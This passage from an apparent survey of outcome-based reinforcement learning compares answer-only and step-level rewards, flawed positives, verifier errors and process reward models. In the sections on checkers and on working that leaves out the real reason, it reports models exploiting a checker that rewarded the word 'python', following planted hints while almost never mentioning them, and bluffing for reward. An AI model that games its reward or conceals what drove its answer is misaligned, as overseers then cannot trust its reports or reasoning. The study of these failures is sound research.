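The model that never saw a problem above level 10 did far better than the one trained only on problems at the test's level. Training only on very easy problems also failed. Answer-only reward did produce sound reasoning in a simpler version of the task, where a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the variables back and then computing them in order.

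Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how a model progresses from easy problems to hard ones. In their theory, the model learns to combine operations it can already carry out one at a time. If the problems get harder in small steps, the model is still learning from one level when the next becomes learnable, and nobody has to schedule the order. If difficulty jumps sharply, training stalls for a long time before the model suddenly improves. They saw both patterns when training models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

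Both theories concern tasks where wrong methods earn little reward. In the chain task, a network that loses track of its chain is right only half the time. Huang and colleagues assume that doing the operations in the wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never gives the right result, which means q is close to zero. The proofs show that answer-only reward can teach a sound method when few other methods work, but not that it would teach that method over a trick that works 40% of the time.

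### How much data each kind of reward needs

Sound methods also take longer to find when they have many steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It gets the whole solution right about once in a million attempts, so a reward for the whole solution would almost always be zero. With a reward for each step, the model could get each one right in about two tries before moving to the next.

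*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves, for simplified language models, that if the starting model gives the right response a reasonable probability α, the number of answer checks needed grows only in proportion to 1/α. Learning responses that the starting model almost never produces may take a number of checks exponential in the length of the response. Rewarding each step can avoid this exponential growth.

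Other theorists have found a much smaller gap, under conditions on what they call coverage. Suppose a learner has a fixed set of past attempts and wants to find a better policy without making new ones. The data covers a new policy well if it contains plenty of examples of each step that the policy would take. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, measure this with the coefficient

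C = max d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

where d_new(s, a) is the probability that the new policy reaches situation s and takes action a there, d_data(s, a) is the same probability for the policy that produced the data, and the maximum is over all situations and actions. A small C means good coverage.

For example, take a task with ten steps and two choices at each, where earlier choices don't affect later situations. The data comes from random choices, and the new policy always makes the better choice. Each better choice appears in half of the attempts, so C is 1/0.5 = 2. But only one attempt in 1,024 contains all ten better choices. If learning required whole attempts like the new policy's, the relevant number would be 1,024, and it would double with each added step.

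Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller number is enough, even if the data records only the total reward for each attempt. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, much as someone could work out the price of each item from a pile of receipts that show only the total. It then uses these estimates as if it had observed them. With H steps and n attempts, the error in estimating a policy's average reward is at most about

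H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n)

where |R| is the number of possible reward functions that the learner considers. An estimate that is too high for one step could in principle hide one that is too low for another. But many attempts pass through the same situation by different routes, so the errors can't keep cancelling out.

The bound leaves room for answer-only data to require more attempts by some power of H. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that the increase is one factor of H, or roughly 20 times as many attempts for a 20-step task. Getting within ε of the best policy takes about H⁴/ε² attempts with only totals, compared with a known lower limit of H³/ε² when every step has its own reward. The paper also shows that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor, using an example with just two actions and nothing to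 learn about how the task unfolds, so the increase comes purely from combining H rewards into one number.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap is also about one factor of H for a learner that gathers its own data, provided that some set of data could cover all the policies it might try. But the paper also constructs a two-step task whose rewards depend on d features. A learner that receives a reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that receives only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. With only the total, the task is as hard as finding a hidden direction in d dimensions when nearly every guess gets the same reward.

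These results are consistent because they assume different conditions that make learning easy. The small gap holds when coverage is good, whatever form the step rewards take. In the two-step task, a learner with step rewards does well because those rewards follow a simple formula that it can fit from a few examples. Adding the rewards together hides that formula. The exponential barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found appears when the starting model almost never produces the right response, a case of poor coverage.

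Language models don't fit the favorable case well. At each step, a model's situation is all the text so far. Two completions that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again, so covering every step means covering whole completions. In the ten-step example, C goes back up from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that choose one token at a time. A model might still treat similar texts alike, which would help, but their theorem doesn't establish how much. The algorithms in these proofs also search through classes of possible reward functions, which is very different from running GRPO on a pretrained model.

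The theorems also don't address soundness. They measure how quickly a learner reaches the highest total reward, and they assume that this total is the sum of the correct step rewards. If crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 earns the full point, a learner that does this succeeds by that measure, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In a formal proof, a right result reached by an invalid step earns nothing. A program checks a proof written in a language such as Lean and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, so a single reward for the whole proof also rewards valid steps. Here the fraction q is zero, so the sound method earns more reward whenever s is above zero.

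But s may be very small. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step proof about 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right half the time almost never does. The reward is also now the product of the step rewards rather than their sum, because one invalid step reduces it to zero, so the theorems about sums don't apply. Ren and Xie prove that learning from a fixed set of attempts can then require on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage of each step. In their worst case, the learner needs more than 260,000 attempts at a 20-step task to bring its expected success rate within 1/8 of the best possible.

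Developers can avoid this worst case by starting from a model that already writes mostly valid steps and mixing in easy theorems, as the work on training data suggests. A proof checker can also report where a proof fails, which provides some step-level supervision without anyone labeling the steps.

Giving partial credit for incomplete proofs can bring back rewards for unsound work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that proves a program meets its specification. The reward gave partial credit to programs that built but failed verification. The average reward rose quickly, but this alone doesn't show that the model got better at writing programs that pass. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles are more direct evidence of the danger. Their models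 stayed 90–99.5% honest when only answers with a valid proof were rewarded, but bluffed when one of the two answers earned a large enough reward without a proof.

A formal check also covers only what the model writes in the formal language. If someone has translated the original question wrongly, the model can earn full reward for a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the model writes a chain of thought in English before the proof, mistakes in that text don't reduce the reward as long as the proof is valid.

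### Learning to check steps from right and wrong answers

Most reasoning is not in a formal language, so someone or something has to judge the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* shows that a model can learn much of how to judge steps from final answers alone. Its method, TIPS, gives a model a problem and a finished solution. The model writes its thoughts, labels each step valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is right. The reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The step labels don't affect the reward, but checking the steps for mistakes is a good way to predict whether the solution is right, so training should encourage it.

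The paper supports this with a theorem about information, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss). Let D be whether the solution is really right, Y the true validity of its steps, R the model's internal state after reading the solution, and Z the thoughts it then writes. The information that the thoughts add about the steps, written I(Z; Y | R), satisfies

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

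H(D | R), the difficulty of the judgment, is how uncertain the outcome is after the model has read the solution but before it writes anything. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate P_e. H(D | Y, R), the residual, is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if the model knew exactly which steps were valid.

Suppose the difficulty is 0.8 bits, the model predicts the wrong outcome 5% of the time, and the residual is 0.1 bits. A 5% error rate corresponds to about 0.29 bits, so the thoughts must contain at least 0.8 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.41 bits about the steps.

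Now suppose that wrong solutions in the training data tend to be longer, and the model can guess most outcomes from length. The difficulty might drop to 0.2 bits. The bound becomes 0.2 − 0.29 − 0.1 = −0.19, which guarantees nothing, because information can't be negative. The model can earn its reward without looking at any step. Flawed positives, which reach the right answer despite an invalid step, also weaken the bound by raising the residual.

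Even 0.41 bits is not much information. A ten-step solution could have its first mistake at any of the ten steps or have no mistake, and identifying which of these 11 possibilities is true can take up to 3.5 bits. A model that could detect that there was a mistake, but not locate it, could satisfy the bound. The main support for TIPS therefore comes from its experiments.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion weights, on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. Its F1 score (which balances performance on flawed and correct solutions) on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The improvement depended on writing out thoughts before labelling. A related model gained 13.9 points in its first pass through the data when it did this, but only 0.7 when it had to give its labels straight away. Training helped less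 with choosing among solutions. When the model picked the best of eight, it got 73.3% right, up from 72.8% before training.

The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where the models had to find the first bad action in a record of tool use. The three models the researchers tested improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, and one of them got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent often fails by leaving something out or searching in the wrong place, without taking any clearly invalid action. Knowing which actions were valid then leaves much of the outcome uncertain, so the residual is large. In math, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it learned a shortcut for predicting outcomes.

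TIPS trains a model to judge solutions rather than write them, and answer-only reward affects the two tasks differently. A judge can't change the solution it reads, so finding an invalid step is often its best evidence that the answer is wrong. A solver chooses its own steps, and when it simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, it gets the same reward whether it divides the top and bottom by 16 or crosses out the 6s.

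## How often do models reach right answers by wrong steps?

Recent studies have found an invalid step in about a tenth to nearly half of completions with the right final answer. The share depends on the model, the kind of problem and the judge that checks for mistakes. Training a model on final answers doesn't necessarily lower this share, even though the model then writes a greater number of sound solutions.

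### Right answers from wrong working

One problem in the 2024 AIME concerns a set A of positive integers. Bob lists every finite, non-empty set of positive integers whose largest member is in A, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the members of A. A number a is the largest member of 2^(a−1) sets, because each smaller number can be included or left out. As a sum of distinct powers of two, 2,024 is 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} and its members add up to 55.

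The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrongly subtracted 1 from each count, tried only sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}, and found that none fitted. It settled on n = 10 anyway and added the numbers from 1 to 10, which also gives the correct answer, 55.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of flawed positives in reinforcement learning, includes examples of right answers reached by wrong steps. In one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct should have reached the equation k³ − 6k² + 12k − 35 = 0, whose only real solution is 5, but it wrote 24k instead of 12k. It tried 5 in the wrong equation, got 60 instead of 0, and wrote that 5 didn't work, but still gave 5 as its final answer.

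Ding and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, check three models' solutions to a large set of math problems, looking only at those that reached the right answer. It found flaws in 20–40% of them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with a reward based only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right-answer solutions were still flawed throughout training.

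A model's reasoning can improve even if the share of its right answers that contain flawed steps stays constant. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and that share stays at 30%, sound solutions rise from 28% of all attempts to 42%, and right answers with flawed steps rise from 12% to 18%.

Ding and colleagues expected the share of flawed positives among right answers to fall as a model improved. When they grouped problems by how often a model solved them, the share was large on problems it rarely solved and much smaller on problems it usually solved. But the overall share didn't fall. They attribute this to the reward, which is the same for flawed and sound solutions, so training keeps reinforcing both. Another possibility is that an improving model keeps getting its first right answers on harder problems, where flaws are common, and these new flawed solutions offset the ones it no longer produces.

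### How well a model can judge the steps

These figures depend on how accurately Qwen3-32B judges solutions. It is given the problem, the right answer and the solution split into paragraphs, and must identify the first paragraph with an error. On a test set of right-answer solutions with known labels, 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it caught 90.8% of the flawed ones. If those rates held during training, a measured share of 30% would mean a true share of about 28%, because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel.

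A different judge could have given a very different figure. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. At those rates, it would have put the true share of 28% at about 40%. Ding and colleagues found that judges like this one flag trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

Judges do worse when the reasoning describes a picture. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. When asked to count the horses in a field, the model missed one, invented another behind a fence, and gave the correct total of four. Lu and colleagues collected about 30,000 completions with right answers that two judge models had both rejected for bad reasoning. People who read 1,000 of them agreed with the judges in 95.8% of cases. Lu and colleagues then tested how many of the 30,000 a judge would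 catch with different amounts of help.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the completion | Qwen3-VL 32B | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 51% |
| The right answer | 50% | 55% |
| A full worked solution | 82% | 82% |

Giving a judge the right answer hardly helps it find flaws, since the completion already agrees with that answer. A worked solution probably helps less than it appears to, because Lu and colleagues had picked these completions using a judge that was given a worked solution. But a judge given only the answer clearly misses many flaws that people recognise.

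In one pass through the training data, Lu and colleagues found about 20,600 flawed positives among 230,000 completions. That is 9% of all completions and, going by their other figures, about 15% of those with right answers. The count leaves out any flaw on which the two judges disagreed, so the real share is probably higher.

A judge that works at the start of training may stop working as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A measured flaw rate that stays at 30% could therefore hide a growing number of flaws that are harder to spot. All these counts come from fairly small open models, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

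### What happens when flawed positives lose their reward

Ding and colleagues first tried treating flawed positives as wrong. The model ended up more accurate than with ordinary training, but it improved more slowly at the start. They concluded that flawed positives help a weak model, which can't yet produce many sound solutions, but hold it back later.

Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, the effect on flawed positives can change during training. Suppose that early in training a group of eight contains one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The average reward is −0.5, so each flawed positive has an advantage of +0.5 (before scaling) and becomes more likely. Later, a group might contain four sound solutions, two flawed positives and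 two wrong answers. The average is now 0.25, so each flawed positive has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. This change happens without a preset schedule, once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

Running Qwen3-32B on every completion would have been too slow, so Ding and colleagues used its labels to train a judge with 4 billion parameters. They rewarded the judge for a correct verdict but reduced the reward if it put the first error in the wrong place, which discouraged guessing. On the test set, the judge did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, and using it added less than 20% to the training time.

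FAPO raised a 32-billion-weight model's average on six tests of math, code and science from 51.0% to 54.8%. A 7-billion-weight model's score rose as the reward for flawed positives fell, from 32.1 at the full reward of 1 to 34.6 at 1/3, 36.8 at 0 and 39.6 at −1/3. These tests count only final answers, so measuring the gains doesn't require trusting the judge. The gains suggest that rewarding flawed positives was holding the models back, even if something else also kept the share of flawed positives at 30%.

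The evidence that the reasoning became sounder is weaker. The table shows the share of the 32-billion-weight model's right answers that had flawed reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test.

| Test | Qwen3-32B's count, ordinary training | Qwen3-32B's count, FAPO | People's count, ordinary training | People's count, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
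| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The judge used in training had learned from Qwen3-32B, which later counted the flawed solutions, so the model may partly have learned to write working that these two judges accept. Human reviewers found the same trend, with flawed solutions falling from 15 in 60 to 9 in 60, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Almost half of the right answers on GPQA-Diamond had flawed working either way, on a test where a blind guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time.

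The number of flawed completions also depends on how a flaw is defined. Taken literally, the definition includes completions that make a mistake, notice it and correct it. Ding and colleagues partly accept this, since they think a model should rely on such corrections early on and then outgrow them, and FAPO's completions did become shorter. Someone who only wants to know whether the final argument is valid would count fewer flaws.

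They also tried rewarding good steps more directly, using the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps, and it stopped improving.

Imitating flawed positives also does a little harm. Lu and colleagues trained a model to copy 50,000 completions, varying the share of flawed positives from zero to 30%. At 30%, the model's score fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on one visual math test and from 63.1% to 61.3% on another. Its scores on perception tests hardly changed.

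### Sounder reasoning or sharper answers

Researchers disagree about whether answer-only training improves a model's reasoning or only makes its most likely answers more frequent. Much of the argument concerns pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training raises pass@1 but narrows the set of problems a model can solve given up to 256 attempts. They concluded that the model already had the ability before this training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, call this explanation "sharpening" and say the field has largely settled on it.

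Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@K rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model outperformed its untrained version on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. They also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning.

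A model with 8 billion weights checked the reasoning in each solution several times. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a judge that sometimes passes bad reasoning will pass some of the untrained model's lucky guesses. That would narrow the gap, so such errors are unlikely to explain it. But the judge could have widened the gap by wrongly rejecting sound reasoning from the untrained model, whose working may be less tidy.

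Later work on the sharpening side describes what improves in more detail. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) divides a model's errors on single attempts into four kinds and measures how GRPO changes each.

| Kind of error | After GRPO |
|---|---|
| Choosing tokens less randomly would fix it | Fewer |
| Taking the most common of many answers would fix it | Fewer |
| The right answer turns up, but another answer is more common | More |
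| The right answer never turns up | No change |

Suppose a model answers one problem correctly in 60% of its attempts and another in 40%, and its wrong attempts at each problem all give the same answer. Fan's result suggests that training makes the model more reliable on the first problem and less reliable on the second, because it settles on the answer it already gives most often.

Fan blames the objective itself. Let q(a) be the share of attempts that give answer a, and let a* be the right answer. Pass@1 is q(a*), which can be written as

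q(a*) = ½ [2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The part in square brackets is a form of the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving each answer its true probability. The last term grows as the model concentrates on fewer answers, right or wrong.

The reward still discourages wrong answers on training problems, because the answer key pushes the model away from its favourite when that favourite is wrong. The model probably learns to commit to its favourites because they are usually right in training, then carries the habit over to problems where nobody has checked the answer.

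Fan counts answers and Wen and colleagues count sound solutions, so both can be right about the same model. Many errors of the first two kinds are slips in a method the model already has. If that method is sound, removing the slips leaves fewer invalid steps, and CoT-Pass@K goes up without the model learning anything new. But a model that usually simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, which gives the correct answer of 1/4, would come to use that invalid method more often.

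Bangera and Gupta looked for signs of better reasoning inside OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, at 13 stages of answer-only training on grade-school math problems. At each stage, they planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's correct solutions, such as adding 3 to a number, and trained a simple classifier to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activations. The classifier's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that training didn't teach the model to represent mistakes more clearly. The clearest internal change was at the final answer.

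That fits sharpening, but the training did little in this case. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The earliest stage the study examined came after 200 rounds of training, so the study would have missed any faster change before that. The range of problems the model could solve also didn't narrow, though the sharpening account predicts that it should. With 256 attempts at each, the model solved 94.5% of the 128 test problems at first and 96.9% at the end, an increase of about three problems.

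*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests why studies disagree about the range of problems a model can solve. It finds that training mostly reuses features the model already had, so it improves results on easy problems much more than on hard ones. Training on hard problems can extend the model's range, but the model forgets how to solve some easier problems. This forgetting hides the gain in subjects where the model has trained heavily, but the model forgets little in subjects outside its training, and pass@K can rise there.

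### When the checker passes wrong answers

In all of these cases the final answer was right. A weak verifier can also reward a wrong answer. This is a particular problem for code, because a program with a bug can pass its tests if none of the test inputs triggers the bug.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects a model. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, comes with about three tests per exercise, and a later project added about a hundred more. Zhang trained copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion weights on the same 250 exercises, using the original tests to reward some copies and the extra tests to reward others. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, which prevents choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

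The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected. An audit found that 47.57% of these were definitely wrong. For most of the rest, either the extra tests were at fault or the verdict was unclear. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 61%, because some exercises account for many of the programs. For two other models, the figures were 45% and 63%. The audit was not part of the registered plan, and its percentages cover only the disputed programs, not all the programs the original tests rewarded.

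The wrong rewards did surprisingly little damage. They raised the training score by 8.37 percentage points, but on new exercises the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. According to the registered analysis, the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was as high in the first rounds as later, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. So the models were making their usual mistakes and sometimes being rewarded for them, with no sign that they were learning to exploit the tests.

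It would be risky to generalise from this result. The models were small and the training lasted 400 rounds, though a run twice as long showed no growth either. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems also passed any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ for every exercise, so there is no single trick for a model to learn.

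Programs that check math answers tend to err in the other direction. According to Gupta and Joshi, these programs almost never pass a wrong answer, but they reject about 7–14% of right ones, often because of notation. A reward in math is therefore good evidence that the answer is right but much weaker evidence that the steps are, while a reward for code checked by only a few tests leaves doubt about the answer too.

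### Working that leaves out the real reason

Checking steps for errors can't reveal a reason that the model never wrote down. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

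They also asked whether outcome-based training would help. They reasoned that a model has to rely on its written working to solve hard problems, so training it on hard math and code might make the working a better record of how it gets its answers. At first, the rate at which the model disclosed the hints rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 41% on GPQA. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

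The reward did not encourage further disclosure, since an answer taken from a hint earned as much whether or not the model mentioned the hint. In a related experiment, the Anthropic team trained models on questions where following a planted hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

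Medical models show a similar gap between their reasoning and their answers. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changed facts in medical exam questions, such as the patient's age or sex, or the severity or presence of a symptom. In 73% of cases, the model's chain of thought didn't mention the new fact and its answer stayed the same. A version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically to reason, still did this about half the time.

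Some of these answers may not have needed to change, because a patient's age doesn't always affect the diagnosis. The automatic check of the chains agreed with human readers on only 68% of a sample, and it did little better than chance on changes to whether a symptom was present. The 73% figure shows that the written reasoning often ignored details of the case, but it doesn't measure how many correct diagnoses relied on invalid steps.

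Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, looked for invalid steps in the reasoning of four models that answer questions about medical images. They had GPT-5-mini compare each sentence of a model's reasoning with an expert's. The earlier the first invalid sentence came, the more likely the final answer was to be wrong. Some completions reached the right answer after an early mistake, and these had fewer invalid sentences afterward than the completions that ended up wrong.

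Their judge was lenient in a way that matters for flawed positives, because it passed any sentence that contributed to the right answer, even one that departed from the expert's reasoning or only named the answer. Jung and colleagues then trained models with a reward that included the share of valid sentences, plus extra penalties for early mistakes. They applied the extra penalties only when the final answer was wrong, because they thought small flaws did no real harm when it was right. Ding and colleagues instead reduced the reward for flawed positives in math, and found that models got more answers right.

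### Problems with no answer to guess

Proofs are a harder test of a model's steps because they usually have no final answer that a model could reach by luck. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model they reported on scored below 5%. Several of these models were already good at competitions that ask only for a number. Some of their mistakes looked like habits from answer-only training, such as boxing a final answer when the proof didn't call for one and assuming that a pattern in a few small cases was true in general.

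In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) responded by training a verifier to read a whole proof, list its problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could get its reward by giving the right score while inventing the problems, so they trained another model to check whether the problems were real. They rewarded the proof-writing model mainly according to the verifier's score and partly for grading its own proof accurately. The model still gets one reward for the whole completion, but an invalid step now lowers it. With many attempts and rounds of checking per problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate competition.

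By late 2026, AI was writing research-level proofs that a computer could check line by line. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the result came with a proof checked in Lean. The scores from early 2025 therefore show what answer-trained models could do then, but give little evidence of what models can prove now.

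Even when Lean accepts a proof, the statement it proves may be faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults. Some statements were impossible to prove, and others were so badly written that a valid proof of them established nothing.

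## Where do step scores come from, and what do they measure?

Final answers can't reveal flawed steps that lead to the right result, so developers who want to catch them need scores for the steps themselves. These usually come from a process reward model (PRM), which learns from steps that already have labels. If a step has the label y (1 for good, 0 for bad) and the PRM gives it the score r, training reduces

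−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

If seven out of ten similar-looking steps are labeled 1, the average of this expression is lowest at r = 0.7. The score therefore estimates how often steps like this one are labeled 1, and the meaning of that label depends entirely on who or what produced it.

### Labels from people

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-4 to write each step on its own line, then showed people its solutions to competition math problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, appropriate and easy to check, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but didn't see a worked solution that might have biased them towards one method.

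In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. If the third of eight steps is wrong, the data contains two steps labelled good, one labelled bad, and no labels for the last five. This saves work, and labellers don't have to decide whether a later step counts as correct if it calculates correctly from a wrong number.

The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest PRM, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. But labellers therefore saw few solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, since only 13% of the solutions in the main phase had a correct final answer.

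The labels also contain some disagreement. To be hired, labellers had to match the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 trial problems. When Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose among solutions, it worked best if they counted neutral steps as good. A score calculated that way estimates whether a step is free of errors, with no extra credit for usefulness.

### Labels from finished answers

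Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic test. For each step, a model called the completer takes the solution up to that point and finishes it N times. The step's soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise.

If 6 of 8 continuations end correctly, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only 1 does, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is still 1. These are called Monte Carlo labels because they use random samples to estimate a probability. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

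Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that such labels predict what will happen later, whereas a step is already right or wrong when the model writes it. The labels can mark a correct step as wrong or a wrong step as correct.

Suppose a model writes 16/64 = 2/6, which is wrong because dividing both numbers by 8 gives 2/8. In six of eight continuations, the completer corrects 2/6 to 2/8 and finishes with 1/4. The wrong step then gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, as a valid step might.

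On a hard problem, the completer may succeed only 5% of the time from a valid first step. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and when they do, either method labels the step 0.

With more continuations, a hard label is less likely to reject a valid step but more likely to accept a wrong one. If the completer recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the hard label accepts the mistaken step 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to theirs as continuations were added. The steps came from grade-school problems, which a completer can usually solve from a valid step, so agreement is probably lower on harder problems.

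A stronger completer can make the labels less informative, because it repairs more mistakes. *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the completer, and more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. A PRM trained on those labels would get very few examples of bad steps.

### Scoring progress

A soft label mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. Suppose one partial solution has a 55% chance of success, and its next step lowers that to 50%. Another has a 20% chance, and its next step raises that to 40%. The soft labels are 0.50 and 0.40, so the harmful step gets the higher score.

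In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead score the change in success rate, which gives −0.05 and +0.20. This change is the step's advantage, which methods like VinePPO also estimate. Setlur and colleagues propose that the success rates should come from a model other than the one being trained, which they call the prover. Training algorithms already estimate the advantage from the model's own results, so adding it again as a bonus leads to the same updates as rewarding answers alone.

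The prover can't be too weak or too strong. A very weak one fails from every starting point, and a very strong one succeeds from every starting point, even after a useless step. Either way, the measured progress is close to zero.

One prover that works is the original model with K attempts and a way to pick the right one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability

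1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a step raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the prover makes K attempts and needs only one to succeed, its chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59 when K is 4, which makes the progress easier to see. When K is 64, the prover succeeds more than 99.8% of the time both before and after the step, so the progress is hardly visible.

Setlur and colleagues argue that step scores should help a model find the right answer rather than measure whether each step is valid, because the model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it searches.

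*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance h_t that a solution goes wrong at step t, given that it was on track until then. The chance of getting through all T steps is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T), and each step's score is log(1 − h_t). If the h values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the third step gets most of the penalty. A solution "goes wrong" when it can no longer reach the right answer, and the training labels come from Math-Shepherd. The scores therefore also measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer.

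### Scores from probability ratios

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 extra completions. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that collecting labels this way and training on them takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They instead get step scores from a model that learns only from final answers.

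Their method, called an implicit PRM, uses two copies of a language model. The reference copy, π_ref, stays fixed. Training changes the other copy, πθ, so that

r(y) = β log [πθ(y) / π_ref(y)]

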